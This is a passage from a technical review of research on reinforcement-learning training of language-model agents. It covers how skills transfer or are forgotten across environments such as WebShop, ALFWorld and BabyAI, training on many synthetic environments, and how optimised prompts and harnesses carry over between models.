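| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.1 |
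| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.2 |

Fifteen of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments went up. Much of the average gain comes from BabyAI, where agents trained elsewhere improved by 10.6 points. Without BabyAI as a test environment, the average gain falls to 1.7 points.

The largest gain and the largest drop were both on WebShop. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, while training in BabyAI cut it from 28.6 to 10.3.

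Xi and colleagues attribute the improvement to searching, a skill that both SearchQA and WebShop require. In one WebShop task, the untrained model pasted the entire request into the search box and got many irrelevant products. The SearchQA-trained agent searched for the key details and picked the right product from the results. This explanation is plausible, but there was little transfer in the other direction, as training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points.

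ALFWorld and SearchQA were the hardest environments to transfer to. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict checking of actions and to rewards that come only with complete success. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, so the agent can't tell what it did wrong. But TextCraft also checks actions strictly and gives no partial credit, and agents trained elsewhere gained 4.2 points there on average, while they lost 1.4 in ALFWorld. The two environments are the same on all five characteristics the study uses to classify environments, so something else must make ALFWorld harder to transfer to.

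Agents also failed in different ways in unfamiliar environments. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the failed attempts into eight types. In WebShop, contradicting or forgetting earlier steps accounted for 4.3% of failures by agents trained there and 21.9% of those by agents trained elsewhere.

The effect of a training environment can depend on the model. Training in BabyAI greatly lowered the 7-billion model's WebShop score but raised the 3-billion model's from 15.3 to 28.4. TextCraft was the best training environment for the larger model's performance elsewhere and the worst for the smaller model's. Results can also differ between studies of the same model. In *TSRL*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld and its WebShop score fell from 26.4 to 22.0, whereas Xi and colleagues saw a rise from 28.6 to 34.3. Researchers at Meta found that performance fell in unseen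 environments.

*Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi and colleagues, ICML 2026) calls transfer to unseen environments "unstable". This fits the results better than "weaker", the word used in the first version of the study.

### Did BabyAI's list of actions cause the damage?

BabyAI shows the agent a list of valid actions at every turn. Xi and colleagues suggest that the 7-billion-parameter model learned to depend on this list during training and so couldn't choose valid actions in environments without one, but they did not test this. The 3-billion-parameter model saw the same list in training and still improved in WebShop, which counts against this explanation.

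Two Stanford students tested the idea in a course report. They trained Qwen2.5-3B in BabyAI with GRPO, once with the list at every turn and once with only a few fixed examples of how to write an action. They then tested both agents in BabyAI and ALFWorld, with and without a list. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Test | Untrained | Trained with the list | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
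| BabyAI, with list | 27.3 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| BabyAI, without list | 18.8 | 27.3 | 28.1 |
| ALFWorld, normal | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| ALFWorld, with list | – | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Training without the list did not improve transfer to ALFWorld, and neither did adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld. The second row is the most direct evidence against the explanation. Hiding the list lowered the untrained model's score by 8.5 points but the list-trained agent's by only 4.8, so training seems to have made the model less dependent on the list.

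The students think that BabyAI teaches agents to act on the nearest plausible object, a habit that works badly in longer household tasks. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to heat an apple. It went to the fridge, found no apple, picked up a potato and got stuck trying to put it in the microwave. But the untrained model also failed almost every ALFWorld game, so this behaviour may not come from BabyAI.

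The students trained each agent only once, and its BabyAI success rate rose by just five points, whereas the same model's score rose by 25 points in the study by Xi and colleagues. The 1.3% success rate in ALFWorld is one win in 80 games, which is too low for the test to have detected any harm from training. The students also didn't test the 7-billion-parameter model or WebShop, where the large loss occurred. Their results make the list an unlikely cause of the small model's poor transfer, but the larger model's loss remains unexplained.

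### Training in several environments in turn

Xi and colleagues also took 7-billion-parameter agents already trained in one environment and trained them in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. The score in the first environment fell by an average of two points. In 17 of the 20 pairs, it fell by less than five points or rose. The largest drop was in TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA.

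In 15 of the 20 pairs, the agent did worse in the second environment than an agent trained only there, although the study describes its performance as equal or better. The average difference over all pairs was 2.3 points. The worst case was BabyAI after ALFWorld, where the agent scored 75.6 instead of 88.8.

Training in a new environment reduced skills an agent had already practised much less than skills it had without practice. After BabyAI training, the WebShop score of an agent that had already trained in WebShop went only from 86.5 to 86.4. BabyAI training cut the untrained model's WebShop score by almost two-thirds, and it cut the score of a TextCraft-trained agent that had not practised in WebShop from 38.3 to 23.0.

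Training in a second environment barely raised scores in environments the agent had never trained in. Those scores averaged 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment. The effects of combining environments were also hard to predict. Training in ALFWorld or WebShop alone improved the BabyAI score, but training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered it from 67.0 to 49.7. An agent scored 25.0 in TextCraft after training in SearchQA and then BabyAI, but 40.6 after training in the opposite order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI works better as the first step because it gives more feedback, so the agent moves from an easier environment to a harder one.

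They also trained agents in all five environments one after another, in a few orders. The final scores were close to those from training on all five at once, although performance in ALFWorld and SearchQA declined more noticeably during the sequence.

### Why does imitation damage old skills more than RL?

Earlier skills survived partly because these agents learned through RL. Fu and colleagues compared RL with imitation directly by training Qwen2.5-7B in WebShop with GRPO, then training it in ALFWorld with different methods. The table shows success rates in percent.

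| Method used in ALFWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Before ALFWorld training | 24.2 | 64.3 |
| Imitating an expert | 64.2 | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 84.3 | 58.7 |
| GRPO with occasional imitation | 85.2 | 68.3 |

When an agent trained on WebShop was then trained on ALFWorld, imitation more than halved its WebShop success rate, while GRPO left it intact. The difference was much smaller in the opposite order. An ALFWorld agent's success rate fell from 74.4% to 69.3% after it imitated WebShop experts, but was still 74.2% after GRPO training on WebShop.

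In these results, supervised warm-up added about six points in ALFWorld but subtracted about six in WebShop. Fu and colleagues avoided this loss with the method in the last row, which shows the agent an expert's action only when all eight attempts in a group fail. Imitation therefore has less influence as the agent improves.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same difference outside agent tasks. They trained models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured the change on that task and the average loss on others, including maths and safety tests. For imitation, they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives both measures in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

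| Model and training task | Imitation: gain / loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

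*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) explains this by how far each training method moves the model from its original behavior. There are usually many ways to do a task well, and RL starts from the ones the model already uses. Suppose a shopping agent succeeds by searching in 30% of its attempts, succeeds by browsing categories in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. If training removes the failures and keeps the balance between the two successful methods, the agent will search 75% of the time and browse 25%. If the agent instead learns to imitate an expert who always browses, it has to give up searching and rely entirely on browsing, which it rarely used before.

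They measure the size of the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over inputs $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model makes the original model's answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, the policy gradient leads to the closest policy that always succeeds. In the proof, they measure closeness by the divergence in the opposite direction, from $\pi$ to $\pi_0$. In the shopping example, that divergence is $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$ for the agent that keeps both methods and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ for the one that copies the expert.

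One experiment tested the idea on a small network that could already recognise clothing. The network had to learn whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and when the digit was even, any even digit counted as a correct answer. The divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whether it had learned by RL or by imitation. In language models, the figure was 71%.

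RL isn't essential for limiting forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network to imitate the set of correct answers closest to its original behaviour, it forgot even less than with RL. Imitating a model already trained with RL worked about as well as RL.

Both studies conclude that learning from its own current attempts helps a model keep its old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a method that learned only from the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, so learning from failures does not explain why GRPO preserves them. Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model, which in most cases made little difference to forgetting.

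The attempts also need to be fairly recent. Chen and colleagues collected correct answers from the original model once and trained on them for two passes, which caused severe forgetting. Collecting new answers before each pass largely prevented it. The severe forgetting fits poorly with the explanation in *RL's Razor*, under which the original model's own correct answers should be the closest possible target. It may occur because repeated training on a fixed set of answers pushes the model towards those exact answers. Chen and colleagues also found only a moderate correlation (0.52) between divergence and forgetting. In one case, a small Llama model diverged further when trained to imitate a larger model than when trained on its own old answers, yet forgot less.

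### When RL forgets too

RL can also damage old skills if the new task is too different from what the model already does. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation that represents the model's old behaviour and the new task as two bell curves. When the model had only one curve, which had to move to the new task, RL erased slightly more of the old behaviour than imitation did (0.70 against 0.64, where 1 is a complete loss). When the model had a separate curve for the new task, imitation erased 0.12 and RL almost nothing, but RL also began to erase old behaviour when the researchers moved the new task further away.

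Models that work with images can also forget earlier tasks as they train on new ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five visual reasoning tasks in turn, including medical images, routes and financial charts. With GRPO, the average score fell from 59.3%, measured right after training on each task, to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With imitation, it fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%. On the route-finding task, the GRPO model finished at 15.3%, below the 20.8% it had scored before any training.

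Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated forgetting by using older datasets, which the model may already have seen in pretraining. They instead chose datasets released in 2025 that were relatively unfamiliar to the model. They also dispute that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting in general. A model can stay close to its old behaviour on new inputs and still change on old ones, unless the tasks are similar.

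Average scores can hide this kind of damage. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models with RL on one kind of visual task and tested them on a range of others. Object-counting performance fell by up to 67% of its original level, but the average over all tests barely changed because other scores rose. Text-only models forgot much less, which may be one reason the agents trained by Xi and colleagues kept their skills well.

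An agent can forget solutions even while it trains on a fixed set of tasks. Tasks that the agent has mastered give GRPO no signal, so later updates for other tasks can undo what it learned. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tested whether this change in which tasks provide a signal is enough to cause forgetting. They collected successful answers from RL runs and trained new copies of the same models to imitate them, either in the original order or shuffled.

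The original order caused more forgetting than shuffled training in all six comparisons. In the clearest case, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learning to program ended an average of 12.4 points below its best earlier success rate on each problem, compared with 4.3 points after shuffled training. Given 64 attempts at each problem, it solved 71.2% of them, compared with 77.6% after shuffled training. Forgetting could be one reason RL sometimes raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Mixing earlier successes back into training reduced the forgetting.

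*Agentic-OPD* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a 3-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO in five areas. The final version solved 2,808 tasks, but 4,553 tasks had each been solved by at least three of the versions saved during training. Part of this difference could be luck. If ten saved versions each tried every task once, with a constant 30% chance of success, about 62% of the tasks would be solved by at least three versions, while the last version would solve 30%, even though the agent had forgotten nothing.

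## Which training choices help an agent in environments it has not seen?

Training in one environment can make an agent worse in others. Researchers at Meta found that this decline was smaller when agents reasoned in text before each action and when training added irrelevant details to what they read. Other groups have trained agents on hundreds or thousands of environments at once. These agents have improved in environments they had never seen, though in the most detailed study the gains were much smaller on hard tasks than on easy ones.

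### Losses after training in one environment

Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment at a time, then tested it in the others. Each run had 150 steps, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per step, or 19,200 attempts. They repeated every run with three random seeds and averaged the success rates of the last four saved versions.

The original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so its performance there could hardly drop. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. The first was trained with RL for 20 steps in WebShop, which raised its success rate there to 34.4%, but it still almost always failed in ScienceWorld. The second had a supervised warm-up on expert ScienceWorld trajectories, mixed with a smaller number of the first model's attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop.

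The table shows success rates in percent, with the training environment in bold.

| Starting model | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing further | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | – |
| First | ALFWorld | **73.0** | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| First | WebShop | 10.8 | **58.0** | 12.8 | – |
| First | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | **48.5** | – |
| Second | Nothing further | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
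| Second | ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Second | WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Second | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| Second | ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Sixteen of the 18 scores in other environments fell, and the remaining two rose by at most 1.5 points. The average drop was 9.5 points for the first starting model and just over 4 for the second.

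### Do longer observations and longer plans help?

Training the second starting model in ScienceWorld reduced its performance in other environments the least, and training it in ALFWorld reduced it the most. Liu and colleagues link this difference to two properties of the training environment.

One is how much text the agent must sift through at each turn, which they measured by the average number of characters in a state. The other is how long a plan the agent needs, which they measured by the average number of turns per attempt. For both measures, the second starting model made 128 attempts of up to 50 turns in each environment, and every failed attempt counted as 50 turns.

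| Trained in | Average loss elsewhere (points) | Characters per state | Turns per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

ScienceWorld and Sokoban are fairly high in both plan length and amount of text, while WebShop needs shorter plans and ALFWorld has much less text. But this is only a correlation across four environments, and neither measure alone puts them in the right order. The researchers call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

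The measures are also crude. The board in the paper's Sokoban example takes only about 400 characters to describe, so most of Sokoban's 3,114 characters are probably rules and instructions repeated every turn. Because failures count as 50 turns, the second measure largely reflects how often the model fails. Sokoban has the highest value on that measure, although its training attempts ended after 15 moves, compared with 50 in ALFWorld.

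Realism doesn't seem to explain the differences. The agent solved 13.0% of ScienceWorld's laboratory tasks after training on Sokoban's puzzles and 10.0% after training on ALFWorld's household tasks, which look much more like ScienceWorld's.

A simpler explanation is that the more agents improve in the training environment, the more they lose in other environments. The success rate rose by 60.6 points in ALFWorld but by only 20.2 in ScienceWorld. To test this explanation, the researchers trained the Sokoban agent for 300 steps, until it had gained about 68 points. It still did better in WebShop than the ALFWorld-trained agent (36.9% against 30.5%), but its score in ScienceWorld fell to 9.7%, about the same as the ALFWorld-trained agent's and below the WebShop-trained agent's 13.8%. Longer training in ScienceWorld also increased the losses in other environments. So the choice of environment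 may matter, but the amount of training probably does too.

### Adding irrelevant details

Adding text to a task is easy, but changing the length of the plan it requires is hard without changing the task itself. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to the agent's observations during training and left the goals, actions and rewards unchanged. They added sentences about invented objects, such as a rusty spoon, in ALFWorld, and advertisements, trivial product features and unsuitable products in WebShop. In Sokoban, they listed objects outside the room that the player couldn't reach, such as a leaking pipe.

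The next table gives the average success rate, in percent, in the environments where the agent did not train.

| Starting model | Trained in | Before this training | Ordinary RL | RL with added details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| First | WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| First | Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| Second | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Second | WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
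| Second | Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

The average improved in all six cases. Of the 15 individual scores behind these averages, 11 rose, one stayed the same and three fell. Two of the three falls were in Sokoban, after the first model trained in ALFWorld or WebShop. Performance in the training environment rose or fell by at most four points. The paper also gives relative gains, but those for the first model are larger than that model's reported success rates imply.

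The added details reduced the average drop in score from 6.8 points to 4.0, but only one of the 15 scores ended up higher than before training.

The researchers see this as causal evidence that richer observations help. But the benefit did not depend on how much text they added. With the second starting model, adding about 16 sentences to an ALFWorld observation produced an average gain of 1.2 points in other environments, while adding only a few lines to WebShop pages produced a gain of 4.4 points. The details may have helped by varying what the agent saw, so that it could not rely on fixed patterns. Comparing random details with an equal amount of unchanging text would help separate the effect of variation from that of richer observations.

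Training with unreliable tools and confusing users can also help. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained Qwen3 models with simulated users who were vague or changed their minds, and with tools that sometimes failed or returned wrong information. At most half of the attempts included such problems, and the difficulty increased only once the agent could cope with the current level. On customer-service and delivery tasks with similar problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's average success rate was 25.9%, compared with 22.1% after ordinary RL. The 32-billion-parameter model gained nearly five percentage points.

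In the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*, the Meituan LongCat Team (2026) used much the same method on a model with 560 billion parameters. On VitaBench, which covers food delivery, shop services and travel, training with such problems raised the success rate from 13.3% to 20.5% on a version of the test that included them. It made little difference on the ordinary version (29.3% against 28.6%). In both studies, the test problems resembled the training problems, so the results mainly show that an agent can learn to handle the kinds of problems it has seen in training.

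Agents may also transfer better if they learn to predict what their actions will do. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) added this kind of training to GRPO for Qwen2.5-1.5B in ALFWorld. The agent then succeeded on 10.8% of tasks in WebShop, where it hadn't trained, compared with 5.7% after GRPO alone. In ALFWorld itself, training on randomly chosen outcomes gave no benefit, so the agent needed accurate information about what its actions did.

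### Reasoning before acting

The agents in the experiments above wrote out their reasoning before each action. When Liu and colleagues removed this reasoning from both training and testing, 13 of 17 scores in other environments fell. The largest drop came when the second model was trained in ALFWorld and tested in WebShop. Its success rate there was 30.5% with reasoning and 1.0% without it. Three of the four scores that rose were in Sokoban.

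Reasoning helped less consistently in the environment where the agent had trained. In three of seven cases, the agent improved more without it. The researchers suggest that an agent trained to act immediately learns shortcuts that work only in that environment, and that having to reason through each step makes an agent rely on them less.

This is plausible, but the researchers don't report how the starting models perform without reasoning, which is an important control. Frozen models can also do worse without reasoning, as PaLM did in WebShop in the ReAct experiments, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with RL. Even so, an agent that has to work in unfamiliar environments should probably reason during both training and use.

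### What supervised warm-up protects

A supervised warm-up can make RL possible for a weak model, but it also affects which skills the model keeps during later training. The second starting model's warm-up covered ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld but not Sokoban. The next table shows how much each model's success rate changed from its starting score.

| Later RL training | Tested in | In the warm-up? | First model | Second model, after warm-up |
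|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | −56% | −11% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | −21% | −9% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | −58% | −22% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | +2% | −36% |

The warm-up protected performance in the environments it covered, even though the ALFWorld and WebShop examples included the model's own failed attempts. Seeing how an environment responds may therefore be enough to make a skill more durable. In Sokoban, which the warm-up left out, later training hurt the second model's performance more than the first's.

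The evidence for this last effect is weaker because it comes from a single environment. Both models started at only 12% to 14% there, so the 36% fall is just five percentage points. If the effect is real, a developer who doesn't know where an agent will be used should choose a short warm-up that covers as many environments as possible.

### Why do two studies of transfer disagree?

Xi and colleagues found that training in one environment raised scores in others by about three points on average, while Liu and colleagues found mostly losses. One reason is that they started with different models. Xi and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models that had no extra training on agent tasks. Liu and colleagues' first Llama model had just been trained on WebShop, so a lower WebShop score after training elsewhere meant it had forgotten some of that training. Even after ALFWorld training, it scored 15.2% on WebShop,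 far above the original Llama's score of close to zero.

Forgetting recent training doesn't explain every loss, however. WebShop training cut the first Llama model's success rate in ALFWorld by 15 points, even though that model had not trained in ALFWorld. In the same test, Qwen2.5-7B lost only 2.4 points, and the 3-billion-parameter version gained 9.9. This suggests that the choice of model matters, although the training settings also differed.

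The choice of test environments also affects the results. Much of the average gain for Qwen2.5-7B came from BabyAI, which the Meta study did not include. That study used Sokoban and ScienceWorld, where even the prepared Llama models started below 20%.

The studies also scored WebShop differently. Xi and colleagues gave partial credit, while Liu and colleagues counted only complete successes. The two measures can differ a lot. In the experiment on predicting the results of actions, the partial-credit score rose from 13.2 to 44.8, while the success rate rose only from 5.7% to 10.8%.

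Most scores in the Meta study fell even though the prompts in all four environments list the available actions at every turn. This makes it less likely that poor transfer comes mainly from losing a list of valid actions, the explanation Xi and colleagues suggested for BabyAI.

### Training on hundreds of environments

Training an agent on many environments at once instead of one might teach it habits that work in a wider range of environments, but building hundreds of them by hand would be expensive.

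Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, used GPT-5 to build 1,000 environments automatically. For each one, GPT-5 generated a setting, such as an online shop, and ten tasks, then built a database, tools for using it and code to help check the agent's work. Each environment cost less than a dollar to build. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on 526 of the environments and tested them on three benchmarks that they had not used to design the training tasks. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe uses real online tools. The table shows scores in percent before and after training.

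| Benchmark | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 54.9 → 64.5 | 53.8 → 65.9 | 61.3 → 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 15.8 → 22.6 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 36.7 → 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 6.1 → 6.7 | 6.7 → 11.2 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

All nine scores rose, although the smallest model's gain on MCP-Universe was one extra task out of 179. The gains were smaller on harder tasks. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on tasks that needed the fewest function calls but only 1.1 points on those that needed the most. On τ²-bench, the gains were 9.3 points on the simplest tasks and 4.5 on the hardest.

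Much larger models have also improved with this kind of training. The Meituan LongCat Team used more than 10,000 environments in over 20 fields. Without the added problems, RL raised its model's score from 10.0% to 28.6% on VitaBench and from 78.8% to 87.1% on τ²-bench. The report doesn't compare these gains with those from training on fewer environments, and the training environments may have included services similar to those in the tests.

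Training an agent on a mixture of environments does not necessarily make it worse in each one. *RISED* (2026) cites several studies in which an agent trained on many environments could match specialists trained separately for each.

### Does the number of environments explain the gains?

In the study by Wang and colleagues, training a 4-billion-parameter model on ten environments made it much worse on the benchmarks, training on 100 made it better, and training on 526 helped further. The result for ten environments fits the losses in the Meta study. But each environment in the Wang study had at most ten tasks, so adding environments also added tasks, and the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered.

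*RLVE* (2025) separates the effect of more kinds of training problem from the effect of more problems of the same kind, though it uses reasoning problems that need only one answer instead of several turns. Its environments are programs that can generate unlimited problems, such as sorting lists or solving Sudokus. The researchers trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of these programs, using the same training settings. All four models did better on 50 other programs as the number of training programs grew. Adding new kinds of problem therefore helped more than adding problems of the same kind.

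In an experiment reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek trained an early version of its model with RL on general agent tasks alone, using 4,417 tasks in 1,827 artificial environments. This substantially raised performance on τ²-bench and two other tool-use benchmarks. A related model trained with RL only on search and coding did not improve on them. DeepSeek had far more search and coding tasks available, about 75,000 in its final training mix, so the variety of the tasks or their similarity to the tests probably mattered more than their number.

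*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that RL with about 120,000 coding environments also improved performance on other kinds of task. However, the training mix also included general tool use, which may account for some of the improvement.

Having many environments is not enough by itself. Wang and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with parts of their method changed, and its gains almost disappeared:

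| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 15.8 | 6.1 |
| Full method | 64.5 | 22.6 | 6.7 |
| Full history in the input, not just recent turns | 55.4 | 15.9 | 6.1 |
| Success judged by code alone | 55.7 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Success judged by a language model alone | 51.9 | 15.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 simulates the environments | 55.5 | 13.7 | 6.1 |

The full method keeps only recent turns in the agent's input, has a language model judge success with the help of code, and runs the environments as real programs. The last row uses the same tasks and tools, but GPT-5 makes up the tools' responses. An agent can apparently train on hundreds of environments and learn almost nothing that transfers if the rewards or tool responses are unreliable or the training setup is otherwise wrong.

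EnvScaler, another set of artificial environments with 191 in total, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on τ²-bench from 26.4% to 39.4%, more than Wang and colleagues' own method did. But the model's BFCLv3 score fell from 53.8% to 36.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's tasks may overlap with τ²-bench, which would explain the uneven results.

### How much depends on the base model?

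Each Qwen3 model improved over its own earlier score, so a stronger base model can't explain the gains, but it can matter more than the training. On τ²-bench, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored 36.7%, ahead of the trained 8-billion-parameter model at 33.5%. But on BFCLv3, even the trained 4-billion-parameter model beat the untrained 14-billion-parameter one. Training seems to have helped most with calling tools correctly, while performance in long customer conversations seems to have depended more on what the model could already do. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the small gains on hard tasks.

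The base model also limits which environments it can learn from. About a quarter of the training tasks remained unsolved throughout the runs, whichever model was trained. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports keeping only artificial tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. A weaker model would have had fewer useful tasks, even with the same number of environments.

The largest Qwen3 model gained the least on τ²-bench, but it trained for only 32 steps, compared with up to 96 for the others, so its smaller gain may not mean that strong models benefit less from this training. Wang and colleagues varied the number of environments only for the smallest model, so their results don't show whether a stronger model could learn equally general skills from fewer environments.

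## Do prompts and stored experience carry over better than trained weights?

Prompts and memories can also be too specific to the conditions they came from. They have a clear advantage when the model changes, because they often keep part of their benefit, while trained weights don't work in a different architecture. When the environment changes, stored experience usually raises scores by a few points and sometimes lowers them, much like RL-trained weights.

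### The same prompt with a different model

Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts for Qwen3 8B using GEPA, which rewrites prompts based on failed attempts. The same prompts, unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The table shows GPT-4.1 Mini's scores.

| Task | Starting prompt | Optimised on Qwen3 8B | Optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini |
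|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 65.7 | 69.0 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.3 | 52.7 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |

The borrowed prompts brought nearly all of the gain on the two search tasks, HotpotQA and HoVer, but little more than a quarter of it on the two sets of maths problems. Advice to search for whatever is still missing describes the task, so it should help any model that can follow it. Maths advice may work more by correcting the habits of one particular model.

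HotpotQA accounts for half of the transferred prompts' average gain. Even so, these prompts outperformed those that three other optimisers had tuned directly on GPT-4.1 Mini.

A larger test with chess puzzles gave more mixed results. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, took the best prompt found for each of seven models and tried it on the others. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

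Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompt, but that prompt made five of the seven other models worse. This may be partly because the best optimiser for Flash Lite produced prompts that consisted mostly of worked examples, and adding only examples lowered the accuracy of four of the eight models in the study. The most portable prompt came from Jev 1.13, a weak model that can only choose from a list of legal moves. That prompt improved all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, compared with 16.3% for the best optimiser run on DeepSeek itself.

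Other studies also found that prompts do less well when borrowed from another model. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), models gained an average of 3.5 points from advice distilled from their own reasoning and 1.3 points from advice distilled from another model's. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average drop of 1.4% on a test of whether one statement follows from another. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) and *APO-DD* (2026), some optimised prompts did worse on a new model than the prompts the optimiser started from.

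### Does a harness suit more than one model?

Whole harnesses have carried over more consistently than prompts alone. *MemoHarness* (2026) developed a harness with GPT-5.3-Codex for Terminal-Bench, then tried it on six other models. All six improved, by an average of 9.8 points, compared with 8.4 for GPT-5.3-Codex. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%.

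The gain from a harness can still depend on the settings it was developed with. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) developed a harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 using GPT-5.4 at its "high" reasoning level. The harness added 7.3 points at that level, but only 2.3 points, or about two of the 89 tasks, when the same model ran one level lower or higher. Across these two other levels and three other models, the gains ranged from 2.3 to 10.1 points.

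How well a harness carries over also depends on the method that produced it. *AutoSaddler* (2026) optimised several harnesses with Claude Opus 4.6 and ran them on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, in a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Haiku scored 30.0% with the default harness, 31.4% with GEPA's and 35.6% with AutoSaddler's.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason a set-up that suits one model may not suit another. They built coding agents on three sizes of Qwen3.5 and varied five parts of the set-up on four scientific tasks. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Extra time that helps a large model could therefore be wasted on a small one. Asking an agent to verify its answer hardly changed how it checked its work, but giving it a verification tool changed this a lot.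 If that holds more widely, it could be one reason harnesses carry over more reliably than prompts.

### What happens when a better model comes out?

A developer can copy a prompt into a new model within minutes but should test it before relying on it, because accuracy fell in a third of the chess pairings. If the old prompt does badly, GEPA can optimise a new one in a few thousand attempts.

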